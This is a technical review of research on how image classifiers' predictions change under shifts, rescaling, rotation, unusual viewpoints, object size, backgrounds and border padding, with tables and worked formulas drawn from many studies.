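Azulay and Weiss repeated the embedding tests with pictures of many sizes. When the embedded picture was about 220 pixels wide, close to the 224-pixel input width of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the network's prediction about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, this rose to about 30% for the more modern networks.

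The experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar size from the other effects of shrinking a picture. A picture 100 pixels wide has about a fifth as many pixels as one 220 pixels wide, so it is harder to recognise. A one-pixel shift is also larger relative to the picture, and the black frame around the picture is much wider.

The CIFAR-10 network without strides stayed stable even when objects were an unfamiliar size. Familiarity can affect stability only if the architecture does not already guarantee invariance.

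### Typical and atypical photographs

In a more direct test, Azulay and Weiss left 1,000 test photographs at their normal size and gave each a typicality score. They compared each photograph's features in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer with those of every ImageNet training image, using normalised correlation (a similarity score with a maximum of 1), and averaged the ten highest scores. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while a dog photographed from a distance among several other objects scores low.

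In the crop test, the probability that a one-pixel shift changed the answer was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. The curves were similar for all three networks plotted, although the typicality score came from ResNet-50 alone. In networks with Zhang's anti-aliasing blur, the probability also rose as typicality fell, but it peaked at about 20%.

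The score measures more than composition, because ResNet-50's features also reflect texture, background and breed. A centred close-up of an unusual-looking dog could therefore score low. Azulay and Weiss show example photographs from both ends of the scale, but they do not report how object size and position differ between the two ends.

### Unfamiliar or just uncertain?

Typical photographs are also easier to classify. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions for atypical inputs are less accurate and more overconfident. In ResNet-50, typicality and confidence are linked almost by construction, because the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the same features that define typicality. Training makes the correct class score well above the others on the training images, so a photograph with features very similar to theirs will usually also have one class that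 scores well above the rest.

Whether a transformation changes a network's answer depends on the margin and the displacement. The margin is the winning class's lead over the runner-up in the network's raw scores, and the displacement is how far those scores move when the image changes. If a network gives "dog" a score of 5 and "fox" a score of 3, the margin is 2. If shifting the image then lowers "dog" by 1.2 to 3.8 and raises "fox" by 1.1 to 4.1, the answer changes to "fox". With a margin of 4, the same changes in score would have left "dog" in front.

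Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the general rule. If γ is the margin and Δ is the list of changes in the scores, the answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, ‖Δ‖ is 1.63, so only margins up to 2.30 are at risk.

Azulay and Weiss hypothesize that transforming a picture changes the network's scores less if the picture is familiar. The rival explanation is that the scores change by the same amount for all pictures, but familiar ones have larger margins.

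Kalita and Singh's measurements favour the rival explanation. They applied six mild changes, including a 2° rotation, to images from four datasets. Displacement was almost uncorrelated with margin for convolutional networks (−0.02), and most of the images whose labels changed had small margins. If typical images have large margins and their scores also move less, displacement should fall as the margin rises, but it didn't. This evidence is indirect because Kalita and Singh did not measure typicality. Rotation was also the only spatial change among the six, and the others, such as noise and compression, could hide a relationship that holds for shifts.

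In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss moved a cropping window by one pixel and checked whether DINOv2's label changed and whether its features still matched the same photograph out of 1,300 from the same class. The label changed 2.4% of the time and the best match 15.2% of the time. The features can evidently move without changing the label, as one would expect if large margins provide much of the stability. But a tiny movement can change the best match if two photographs are almost equally good matches, so the 15.2% doesn't show that the features moved far. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Networks trained on transformed copies of images stayed accurate under the transformations, although their raw scores changed considerably.

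Azulay and Weiss tried to rule out near-ties by also measuring the average change in the probability that the network gives its original answer. It also changed more for atypical photographs. But the same change in margin affects probabilities most when two classes are close. With two classes, reducing the margin from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability from 62% to 38%, while reducing it from 6 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 99.3%. Near-ties would therefore also produce larger changes in probability for atypical photographs.

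They also checked whether confidence predicts instability as well as typicality does. It predicted instability, but seemingly less strongly, which is some evidence that typicality adds predictive information beyond confidence. However, they used one network's confidence to predict the instability of other networks, whose margins on the same photograph may differ. A fairer test would compare typical and atypical photographs for which the same network has equal margins, but nobody seems to have done this.

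The hypothesis that networks learn invariance only for familiar images is probably too strong. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that rotation invariance learned from rotated training images "mildly generalizes" to images from other sources. Biscione and Bowers found that a network trained on letters in scattered positions could recognise digits in new positions.

### How large are the objects in ImageNet?

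*Corner Cases* gives each ImageNet class a size score, the average share of the image that an object's bounding box covers. It averages over the M images in a class, and over the Nᵢ objects in each, as the centre score does:

S = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) / (Hᵢ Wᵢ)

Here h and w are the height and width of the object's box, and H and W are those of the image. Balance beam has the lowest score. Across the dataset, the scores average about half the image.

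Other sources give a lower figure. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the benchmark's annual contest, puts the average at 35.8% of the image's area, compared with 24.1% for PASCAL VOC, an older collection. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) measured the area of ImageNet's bounding boxes as a fraction of the image and found that the square roots of these fractions are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, which implies that the average box covers about a third of the image.

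The averaging method may explain part of the gap. Suppose one photograph has a single object covering 60% of it, and another has four objects covering 10% each. The size score averages within each photograph first and gives 35%, while a plain average over the five objects gives 20%. By either method, objects in ImageNet are large compared with those in some other collections. In Open Images, 43% of boxes cover less than 1% of the picture, while the even spread implies that only about 10% do in ImageNet.

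The embedding tests therefore used very unfamiliar object sizes. An object that covers a third to a half of a square photograph covers only 7% to 10% of the canvas once the photograph is shrunk to 100 pixels wide.

### Accuracy on small objects

*Corner Cases* also tested how accuracy depends on object size. The researchers cut out the contents of each object's box, used software to fill the hole, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. The table shows accuracy when the object was in the centre of its own background, which was always 224 pixels wide.

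| Model | Ordinary images | 112 pixels (25% of area) | 84 pixels (14%) | 56 pixels (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 74.4% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 66.6% | 40.8% |
| Hiera-Base | 84.5% | 74.1% | 67.6% | 49.5% |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 41.4% |

Halving the object's width from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 20 to 32 points, more than moving it to a corner did at any of the three sizes.

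Small objects are unfamiliar to the classifier, but they also contain fewer pixels and leave more of the background visible. Further training of the ResNet-50 on pasted objects helps to separate these causes. The training images had equal numbers of objects at each size, in each position and on each type of background. Accuracy rose by 5 points for the largest objects (to 77.2%) and by 16 points for the smallest (to 62.3%), which narrowed the gap between them from 27 points to 15. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain nearly half of the original gap, and the remaining 15 points may come mostly from missing detail.

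*ImageNet-E* (2023), a benchmark of edited ImageNet pictures, shrinks objects to 5% of the image before testing position, because large objects have little room to move. Its position test therefore covers only unusually small objects.

Vision-language models also do worse on small objects. In *CIVET* (2025), shrinking objects lowered accuracy in most cases for every model tested. Chew and colleagues found that two OpenCLIP models were more accurate on larger objects in their grid test, but the gap between central and off-centre objects remained.

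### What people notice in ImageNet photographs

Pasted objects can look artificial. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) studied the original photographs instead. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three prototypes of its class and ticked which of 16 listed differences they saw. The prototypes were the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. The table gives the counts for the differences most closely related to composition.

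| Difference from the prototypes | Ticked | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pose or position | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Smaller object | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Partial view (object cut off by the frame) | 1,504 | 640 |
| Larger object | 390 | 151 |

Annotators marked pose or position as different in 80% of the images, but noted a smaller object in only 6% and a larger one in under 1%. This suggests that objects vary much less in size than in pose or position, although annotators may notice size less. Dogs varied more in pose than other classes and were less often marked as smaller, so the Tibetan terrier images may make object sizes across ImageNet seem more uniform than they are.

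To find out which differences cause mistakes, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues divided a model's error rate on images with a given main difference by its overall error rate. For example, a model that misclassifies 20% of all images and 30% of those with smaller objects has an error ratio of 1.5. Most of the 2,200 models they studied had similar weaknesses. The models did relatively well on images that differed in pose or showed a partial view, and worst on unusual textures, unusual subtypes and partly hidden objects.

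The good result for pose does not show that models can handle any pose or position. Images that differ from the prototypes mainly in pose probably resemble them in most other ways. The category also combines pose with position, so the result does not separate their effects.

Results for smaller objects depended on the class. For DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the error ratio was 2.7 for birds and 1.9 for furniture, but 0.9 for dogs. DINO therefore made slightly fewer errors when the dog looked small in the picture than on dog pictures overall, even though such pictures are rare in ImageNet. The annotations cover mistakes on unshifted images, so they can't show whether predictions for these pictures are less stable when the image shifts.

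Random crops may make the size problem worse. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with stronger cropping, the error ratio fell for pose and partial views but rose for smaller objects. A likely reason is that random crops make objects look larger in training than in testing, a mismatch that Touvron and colleagues described. But the ratio is relative to the model's other errors, so it can rise even if the network doesn't misclassify more small objects.

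### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the typicality test on models from 2025 or 2026. Average stability has improved since the original experiment, but atypical photographs could still be very unstable. DINOv2's label changed in 2.4% of one-pixel shifts. If all those changes occurred in the least typical tenth of the photographs, the rate in that tenth would be 24%, close to the peak that Azulay and Weiss found. Shifman and Weiss did not sort their photographs by typicality, so their results can't show whether this happens.

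Better anti-aliasing limits how large such an effect can be. Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 alias-free model changed its prediction in 0.8% of whole-pixel wrap-around shifts. Even if all those changes occurred in the least typical tenth of images, the rate there would be 8%.

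## Why are some datasets more sensitive to rotation than others?

A classifier is most sensitive to rotation when its training images nearly always show things the same way up. Handwritten digits, street scenes and most other photographs have a usual orientation, so a network trained on them rarely sees anything upside down. Aerial, microscope and galaxy images generally have no usual orientation, because nothing in the scene determines which side is the top. This does not guarantee stability, since some aerial classifiers lose almost no accuracy under rotation but others lose nearly 10 percentage points.

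Photographs contain strong clues to which way is up. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, rotated COCO photographs by random angles and trained networks to estimate the angle. The best network was off by 3.76° on average, compared with 90° for random guessing. Woehrer lists aerial views among images that lack these clues, and *Invariant Deep Compressible Covariance Pooling for Aerial Scene Categorization* (2020) describes overhead images as having "no dominant left–right or up–down relationships".

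### Measuring orientation bias

Lawrence and colleagues measure a dataset's orientation bias without class labels by training a small network to tell original images from rotated ones. They split the dataset into two halves at random and rotate every image in one half by a random amount. The score is the network's accuracy on new images. If the dataset has no orientation bias, rotated images look just like the originals and the score is 50%.

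For a finite set of r rotations, suppose an object appears in orientation i with probability θᵢ. The best score any network could achieve is

m = 1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ)

An original image has orientation i with probability θᵢ, and a rotated one has it with probability 1/r. The best strategy is to guess whichever type of image is more likely at each orientation, so the smaller of the two probabilities contributes to the error. It is multiplied by ½ because there are equal numbers of original and rotated images. The table shows the calculation for four quarter-turns, where 1/r = ¼.

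| How the object appears | Sum of the smaller probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always upright | ¼ + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.25 | 87.5% |
| Upright or upside down, equally often | ¼ + ¼ + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 75% |
| Upright 70% of the time, 10% for each other turn | ¼ + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55 | 72.5% |
| All four equally often | ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 | 50% |

The maximum is 87.5% because a quarter of the "rotated" images are rotated by 0° and look like originals. When images can be rotated by any angle, this almost never happens, so the maximum is 100%.

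The datasets in the second and third rows have similar scores, but they would probably produce very different networks. The second contains no sideways objects, while the third has a few examples of every rotation. The score measures how uneven the orientations are, but it doesn't predict which rotations a network will fail on.

MNIST scored 86.9% for quarter-turns, close to the maximum. ModelNet40, which contains point clouds of 3D shapes in 40 classes rather than images, scored 93.9% for arbitrary rotations in three dimensions.

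The score can be too low if the small network fails to detect the bias. The score was about 50% on a toy dataset with complete bias, because detecting the bias required solving a hard classification problem. It can also be too high if rotation leaves technical traces. Woehrer found that JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks in photographs. The grid turns with the picture, so a network can detect the angle from it without using the image's content. Compressing each image again after rotation suppressed this shortcut. A test for orientation bias on JPEG photographs would need the same precaution at most angles, though probably not for quarter-turns, which map a square grid onto itself.

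### Digits and 3D shapes

Lawrence and colleagues also trained classifiers with and without random rotations, and tested each on original and rotated examples.

| Training | MNIST, original | MNIST, rotated | ModelNet40, original | ModelNet40, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotations | 98.8% | 40.7% | 78.14% | 16.91% |
| Random rotations | 97.6% | 97.6% | 61.97% | 62.39% |

Without augmentation, the MNIST network retained 41% of its accuracy and the ModelNet40 network 22%. These figures don't show which dataset is more sensitive, because the digits were only rotated by quarter-turns in the plane, while the 3D shapes could end up in any orientation. A second type of network was more accurate on the original ModelNet40 shapes (84.5%) but even worse on the rotated ones (7.9%).

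The MNIST figure also understates the effect of rotation, because about a quarter of the test digits should have received a turn of 0°. If the network got 98.8% of those right, its accuracy on the digits that were turned was only about 21%. It did badly on 6s and 9s and better on 0s and 8s, which look much the same upside down. The turns were also much larger than the 30° limit in the older comparison, where MNIST networks still had a worst-case accuracy of 71%.

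### Aerial images

Quarter-turns can be almost harmless on aerial images. In *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Yan, Guo and Zhou (2026) used NWPU-RESISC45, which has 31,500 overhead images of 45 kinds of scene, such as airports and forests. They trained a small ResNet on 25 kinds and tested it on 10 others. In each test round, the network received one or five labelled examples of each of five new kinds, then classified other images into those five kinds.

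Rotating those images by 90°, 180° or 270° lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points with one example per class and 0.06 with five, although the training included mirror images but no rotated ones. This stability can't be explained by the task being easy, because the network's ordinary accuracy with one example per class was only about 69%.

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) also tested angles that require blending pixels. They rotated aerial photographs from AID, which has 30 classes, by 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° and 90°. The models were first trained on large collections of overhead images, and then a final layer was trained on the AID classes. The first two models in the table are relatives of CLIP that learned to match overhead images with captions. The others learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

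| Model | Original | Rotated | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | 97.40% | 97.20% | 99.8% |
| RemoteCLIP (large) | 95.45% | 95.01% | 99.5% |
| SatMAE | 72.05% | 69.15% | 96.0% |
| SatMAE++ | 91.35% | 85.49% | 93.6% |
| RVSA | 84.60% | 76.88% | 90.9% |
| Scale-MAE | 75.75% | 66.15% | 87.3% |

The table leaves out another model, SATLAS, because its published scores for rotation and rescaling are identical (72.54%), which may be a copying error.

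The best comparison between aerial images and ordinary photographs comes from CLIP and its relatives. When the images were rotated, the relatives retained over 99% of their accuracy on aerial images, whereas CLIP itself retained 87% on ImageNet. Part of this gap may arise because the ImageNet test used a wider range of angles, including upside down. But quarter-turns and half-turns barely lowered accuracy in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, which suggests that the wider range is not the main reason.

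Scale-MAE, however, retained no more on aerial images than CLIP did on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest that models trained to reconstruct images depend more on local detail, which makes them more sensitive to damaged images in general. Position may also play a role, since Pawlowsky and colleagues found a strong position signal in the output of a model trained this way. A final layer trained only on unrotated images could learn to rely on that signal. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

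Neither study measured the orientation bias of its images, which may not be zero. Overhead images usually have north at the top, for example, and midday shadows point north across much of the northern hemisphere. The results are also not direct evidence about microscope or galaxy images, which differ from aerial photographs in many ways besides orientation.

Rotated training images even seem to help on ordinary aerial photographs. When Yan and colleagues added rotated copies, accuracy on unrotated NWPU-RESISC45 images rose by 1.1 points with one example per class and by 0.9 with five, and the gains on AID were similar. But the rotated copies also doubled the number of images the network processed at each training step, and the study didn't include a comparison run with two unrotated copies. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a gain of about a point could be partly luck.

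### When orientation helps to identify the object

Augmentation lowered accuracy on the original examples by 1.2 points on MNIST and 16 points on ModelNet40. This can happen when orientation helps identify the label. For example, a network trained on rotated digits can no longer use orientation to tell a 6 from a 9.

The effect on MNIST was smaller than this example suggests. About a fifth of the digits are 6s and 9s. If rotation made them impossible to tell apart, the network would have to guess between them, and accuracy would fall by about 10 points. It fell by only 1.2 points, so most handwritten 6s and 9s must differ in other ways, such as how straight the tail is.

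The first measure can't show whether orientation is useful in this way, because it ignores the labels. Lawrence and colleagues therefore propose a second one, which tests how well orientation alone predicts the label:

1. A small, untrained network assigns an orientation to each example. It is equivariant, so the assigned orientation turns with the example.
2. A second network learns to predict the label from the assigned orientation, without seeing the example itself.
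3. They repeat this with randomly rotated examples, which removes any link between orientation and label.
4. They divide the first accuracy by the second. If the result is well above 1, orientation carries useful information.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. A classifier can then label every image correctly from orientation alone, but its accuracy falls to 50% after random rotation, so the ratio of the two accuracies is 2.

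On ModelNet40, orientation predicted the class 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. This is consistent with the large loss from augmentation on this dataset.

QM7b, a collection of small molecules, scored 90% on the first measure, so its molecules have strongly preferred orientations. But its second measure was only 1.03 when the task was to predict a molecule's dipole moment, which describes how its electric charge is distributed. Augmentation roughly halved the prediction error, even on unrotated molecules. Lawrence and colleagues then realigned the molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis. The second measure rose to 3.54, and an ordinary network without augmentation now did better than an equivariant one. Only the molecules' alignment had changed, so this is good evidence that the link between orientation and label matters.

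The second measure worked poorly on MNIST. With only four possible orientations, the second network can predict at most four different digits, so it can't get more than about 40% right. The measure may also be misleading when any angle is possible, because the untrained network assigns orientations relative to an arbitrary reference that depends on the shape. The exact angle could therefore reveal which shape it is, even if orientation has no natural connection with the label.

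Augmentation can do harm even if the correct label never depends on orientation. Lawrence and colleagues show this for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Suppose there are n training examples and d features, of which d₀ stay the same under rotation, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If there are enough examples (n > d + 1), the expected error is

σ² d / (n − d − 1) without augmentation
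σ² d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with unlimited augmentation

With 101 examples and 50 features, 10 of which are unchanging, the error is σ² without augmentation and 0.11σ² with it. Augmentation always helps in this case because it leaves the model with fewer features to learn about.

Augmentation can instead increase error when there are more features than examples, a case that more closely resembles large neural networks. Some features that change under rotation may be correlated with features that don't, so they give the classifier a second source of the same information. Augmentation prevents the classifier from using that source. In a simulation with 100 examples and 500 features, augmentation increased the error when these correlations were strong.

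One compromise is to augment the training data only with rotations that occur naturally. Lawrence and colleagues did this with the network from their first measure, keeping a rotated training image only if the network gave it at least a 45% chance of being an original. They tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits with none rotated, all rotated, or only the 3s, 4s and 5s rotated. In each case, accuracy was close to that of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better.

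### Turning images upright before classifying them

Large models trained on web photographs have learned which way up things usually are. Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCAL, uses these models to turn an image to its most typical orientation before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The classifier and the models that choose the orientation need no further training.

For rotations, FoCAL makes eight copies of the image, rotated in 45° steps, and gives each a two-part score. One part uses CLIP and is better when one label fits the copy much more closely than the average label. The other uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise. FoCAL adds noise to the copy and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise, since the prediction is usually better for typical images.

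Using both CLIP and Stable Diffusion, FoCAL chose the right orientation 89.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% using CLIP alone, 82.7% using Stable Diffusion alone and 12.5% for random guessing. Neither model was trained to recognise orientation, so they must have learned it from the orientation bias of their training images.

The next table adds FoCAL to the earlier ImageNet results. "Turned back" means that Singhal and colleagues rotated each image back by the known angle, which restores the orientation but not the corners and fine detail that rotation destroys.

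| Classifier | Upright | Rotated | Rotated, with FoCAL | Rotated, turned back | Upright, with FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% | 72.7% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

Rotation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 24.3 points, and turning the images back recovered 21.8 points. About 90% of the loss therefore comes from the unfamiliar orientation and about 10% from lost corners and blurring. The proportions are the same for the vision transformer, and for CLIP the unfamiliar orientation explains 82% of the loss. Blurring is therefore only a minor cause of errors under rotation at ImageNet's resolution.

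FoCAL sometimes turns an upright image the wrong way. ResNet-50 lost 8.9 points on upright images, while CLIP lost only 1.9. The method would also have little basis for choosing an orientation for aerial images, because none is much more typical than the others, but rotation would do little harm to accuracy on those images anyway.

Datasets whose images are usually oriented the same way can still differ in sensitivity to rotation. Singhal and colleagues tested CLIP on rotated images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which all contain mostly upright photographs.

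| Dataset | Image width | Rotated | Rotated, with FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 65.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 pixels | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| STL-10 | 96 pixels | 93.4% | 97.5% |

FoCAL recovered 28 points of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 4 on STL-10, although the two datasets have similar classes. Training on ImageNet could have explained STL-10's advantage in the earlier comparison. That explanation is weaker here because CLIP learned from captioned web images, so CIFAR-10's low resolution becomes a more likely cause. Blurring from rotation can't be the main reason, since CLIP misclassified only 6.3% of the CIFAR-10 images after FoCAL turned them upright. Perhaps a small image contains too few other clues when the object's orientation is unfamiliar.

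### Unusual viewpoints

Turning an object in three dimensions hides some of its sides and exposes others. Photographs are also biased toward certain views. For example, people often photograph a bus from the front or side but hardly ever from below.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this with detailed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects on a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised 83% of the ordinary views. When they chose the object's rotation, position and distance at random, it recognised only 3.09% of views for the median object.

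Distance, as well as unusual rotation, contributed to this very low figure. Random distances made some objects tiny, and the views that the classifier got right were mostly close-ups. Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the classifier recognised and randomly changed one setting at a time, which separates the causes better.

| Setting changed | Typical failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 83% |
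| Tilting sideways | 81% |
| Distance from the camera | 81% |
| Turning about the vertical axis | 69% |
| Vertical position | 49% |
| Horizontal position | 42% |

Rotation about the vertical axis was the least harmful, as one would expect if photographers take pictures of vehicles from all sides but rarely see them tipped over. Small rotations could also cause errors, and the smallest harmful rotation found was typically between 8° and 10°, depending on the axis.

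Alcorn and colleagues report that other ImageNet networks also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them, but this is weak evidence of a shared weakness because it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The 75.5% rate for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, may be more informative, but they don't report its error rate on random poses.

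Adding unusual poses to AlexNet's training reduced its error rate on the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. With about one 3D model per class, the network probably learned what those particular models look like from every side, which doesn't help much with other objects in the class. Ball-like objects were much easier to recognise in random poses, which fits the orientation-bias explanation because a ball looks similar from every side.

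ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019) tests classifiers on real photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) describes how paid volunteers photographed household objects with a phone app that varied the rotation, viewpoint and background. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were about 40 to 45 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

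Rotation can't explain all of that drop, because ObjectNet photographs are also more cluttered. Borji drew boxes around the objects in the shared categories and gave the classifiers only the contents of each box. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results for whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%, although cropping does not change their orientation. A large gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet remained, but it reflects other differences as well as rotation and viewpoint, and Borji found many of the pictures hard even for people.

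Newer models still have trouble with unusual viewpoints. Singhal and colleagues rendered 3D objects from many directions and ranked each object's views by how well a version of CLIP recognised them. On the hardest views, CLIP's accuracy was only 12%. It rose to 62% when they used another model to reconstruct the object in 3D from that single view, rendered the reconstruction from 60 directions, and used FoCAL to choose the most typical rendering.

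Much of that improvement could be had by switching to almost any other view, because the hardest views were the ones the classifier had recognised worst. A single random view from the reconstruction raised accuracy to 56%. Choosing the most typical view made more difference across all starting views, with an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 67.8% for a random view.

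## How do backgrounds and image borders change the result?

Backgrounds and borders can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as the transformation under test. When Engstrom and colleagues added black margins to their images and retrained the networks, worst-case accuracy under shifts rose by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 32 points on ImageNet. Networks also use the background as a clue to the label. In tests with pasted objects, putting the object on a random background lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy far more than moving the object from the centre to a corner.

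### The gap at the edge

Black fill matches the background of an MNIST digit, but on a photograph it adds black shapes with sharp edges. Shifting a photograph by a tenth of its width in both directions turns 19% of the picture black. A 30° rotation turns 15% of it black, in triangles along the edges.

Black areas can mislead a network as well as hide content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out more and more 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 increasingly gave a few unrelated answers, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers soon changed even when the least important squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers had little to do with the original ones. Another ResNet-50, trained on photographs with half the squares missing, changed its answers much less often.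 Black is therefore a problem mainly for networks that have not trained with it. The black border left by a shift probably does less harm than scattered squares covering the same area, because a single strip looks less like a crossword.

### Images with black margins

A shift normally pushes part of the picture out of the frame, and losing that part could cause errors by itself. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with enough black that no rotation or shift in the test cut anything off. A 32-pixel picture needs a canvas about 50 pixels wide. They trained new networks on the padded images and repeated the attack. The table gives worst-case accuracy under shifts alone.

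| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with margins | ImageNet | ImageNet with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.17% | 83.38% | 60.42% | 28.03% |
| Standard without random crops | 46.07% | 47.94% | 45.17% | 8.87% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 79.01% | 82.28% | 45.72% | 45.33% |

The margins reverse the ranking of the two datasets under shifts. With standard training and no margins, classifiers retain 71% of their ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet. With margins, they retain 91% on CIFAR-10 and only 38% on ImageNet. Comparing datasets with only one border treatment can therefore mislead readers about which images are harder to classify after a shift.

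Under rotations alone, the margins lowered worst-case accuracy from 25% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 45% to 24% on ImageNet. Under the combined attack, worst-case accuracy rose from 3% to 7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 31% to 15% on ImageNet.

Preserving the edges of images brought no improvement for rotations or on ImageNet, but it removed about two-thirds of the accuracy loss from the worst shifts on CIFAR-10. Those shifts lowered accuracy by 26 points without margins and by 8 points with them. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that lost content does not explain the networks' errors, and *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* repeats this conclusion. It is right for rotations and for ImageNet but too strong for shifts on CIFAR-10.

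### Why did the margins help on one dataset and hurt on the other?

Nobody seems to have tested this, so the explanations below are conjecture.

On CIFAR-10, the margins may improve accuracy by keeping content in the frame. Shifting an image by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically pushes 18% of it out of the frame. The standard network was trained with random crops, which already make it more robust to shifts, so missing content may cause most of its remaining errors. The network trained without crops makes errors because of the shift itself, and preserving the edges raised its accuracy by only 2 points.

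On ImageNet, the problem may be the outline of the photograph against the black frame around it. Many of the random crops in standard ImageNet training would cut off part of the frame, so few training images would show the whole frame in different positions. Training with random rotations and shifts provides such images, and accuracy was then almost the same without the frame (45.7%) as with it (45.3%). When the network was trained without crops, the frame never moved, and accuracy fell to 9%.

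This explanation is incomplete, because the frame never moved for the CIFAR-10 network trained without crops either, and the margins did not harm that network. The ImageNet network also has to choose among 1,000 classes. The objects in its images may also have been smaller, if Engstrom and colleagues shrank the padded photographs to the usual input size, although accuracy on unshifted images fell by only 2 points.

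Islam and colleagues found that the colour of the margin around a picture has little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary network trained with that margin. They placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions on canvases up to 13 times as wide as the picture and trained a ResNet-18 for each canvas colour. On the largest canvas, accuracy was 81.7% with black, 80.5% with the dataset's average colour and 79.7% with white. Accuracy varied much more in networks without zero padding inside their layers, at 78.8%, 48.7% and 24.9% respectively. They suggest that white or average-coloured canvases create spurious responses around the edge of the picture. However, they rescaled the pixel values of the pictures but not those of the canvas, so black may have been close to the average value of the rescaled pictures.

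### Reflection instead of black

On CIFAR-10 only, Engstrom and colleagues also filled the gap with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. This avoids the sharp black edge but can duplicate parts of an object. The table covers combined shifts and rotations.

| Training | Random, black fill | Random, reflection | Worst case, black fill | Worst case, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.76% | 66.42% | 8.08% | 5.37% |
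| Augmentation with black fill | 91.09% | 87.67% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Augmentation with reflection | 88.43% | 91.05% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Augmentation with both | 90.98% | 91.28% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

For the standard network, reflection padding raised average-case accuracy by nearly 6 points but did not raise worst-case accuracy. Black fill is therefore not the main reason that rotations and shifts fool CIFAR-10 networks. The small worst-case difference between the fills means little, because the same attack with black fill reduced accuracy to 2.80% in the main experiment and to 8.08% in this one. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

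The border fill matters much more after augmentation. A network trained with black fill lost 19 points of worst-case accuracy when tested with reflection, and one trained with reflection lost 12 points when tested with black. Part of the apparent invariance to rotation is therefore familiarity with a particular border. A network trained with both fills did nearly as well on each test as the one trained only with that test's fill.

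Reflection padding also seems to make the border harder for the network to detect. Islam and colleagues varied the padding inside a small network's layers and tested how well horizontal position could be predicted from its features. The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with wrap-around padding, and 0.21 with reflection, which was about the same as with no padding. Wrap-around often creates a sudden change at the border because opposite edges of a photograph seldom match.

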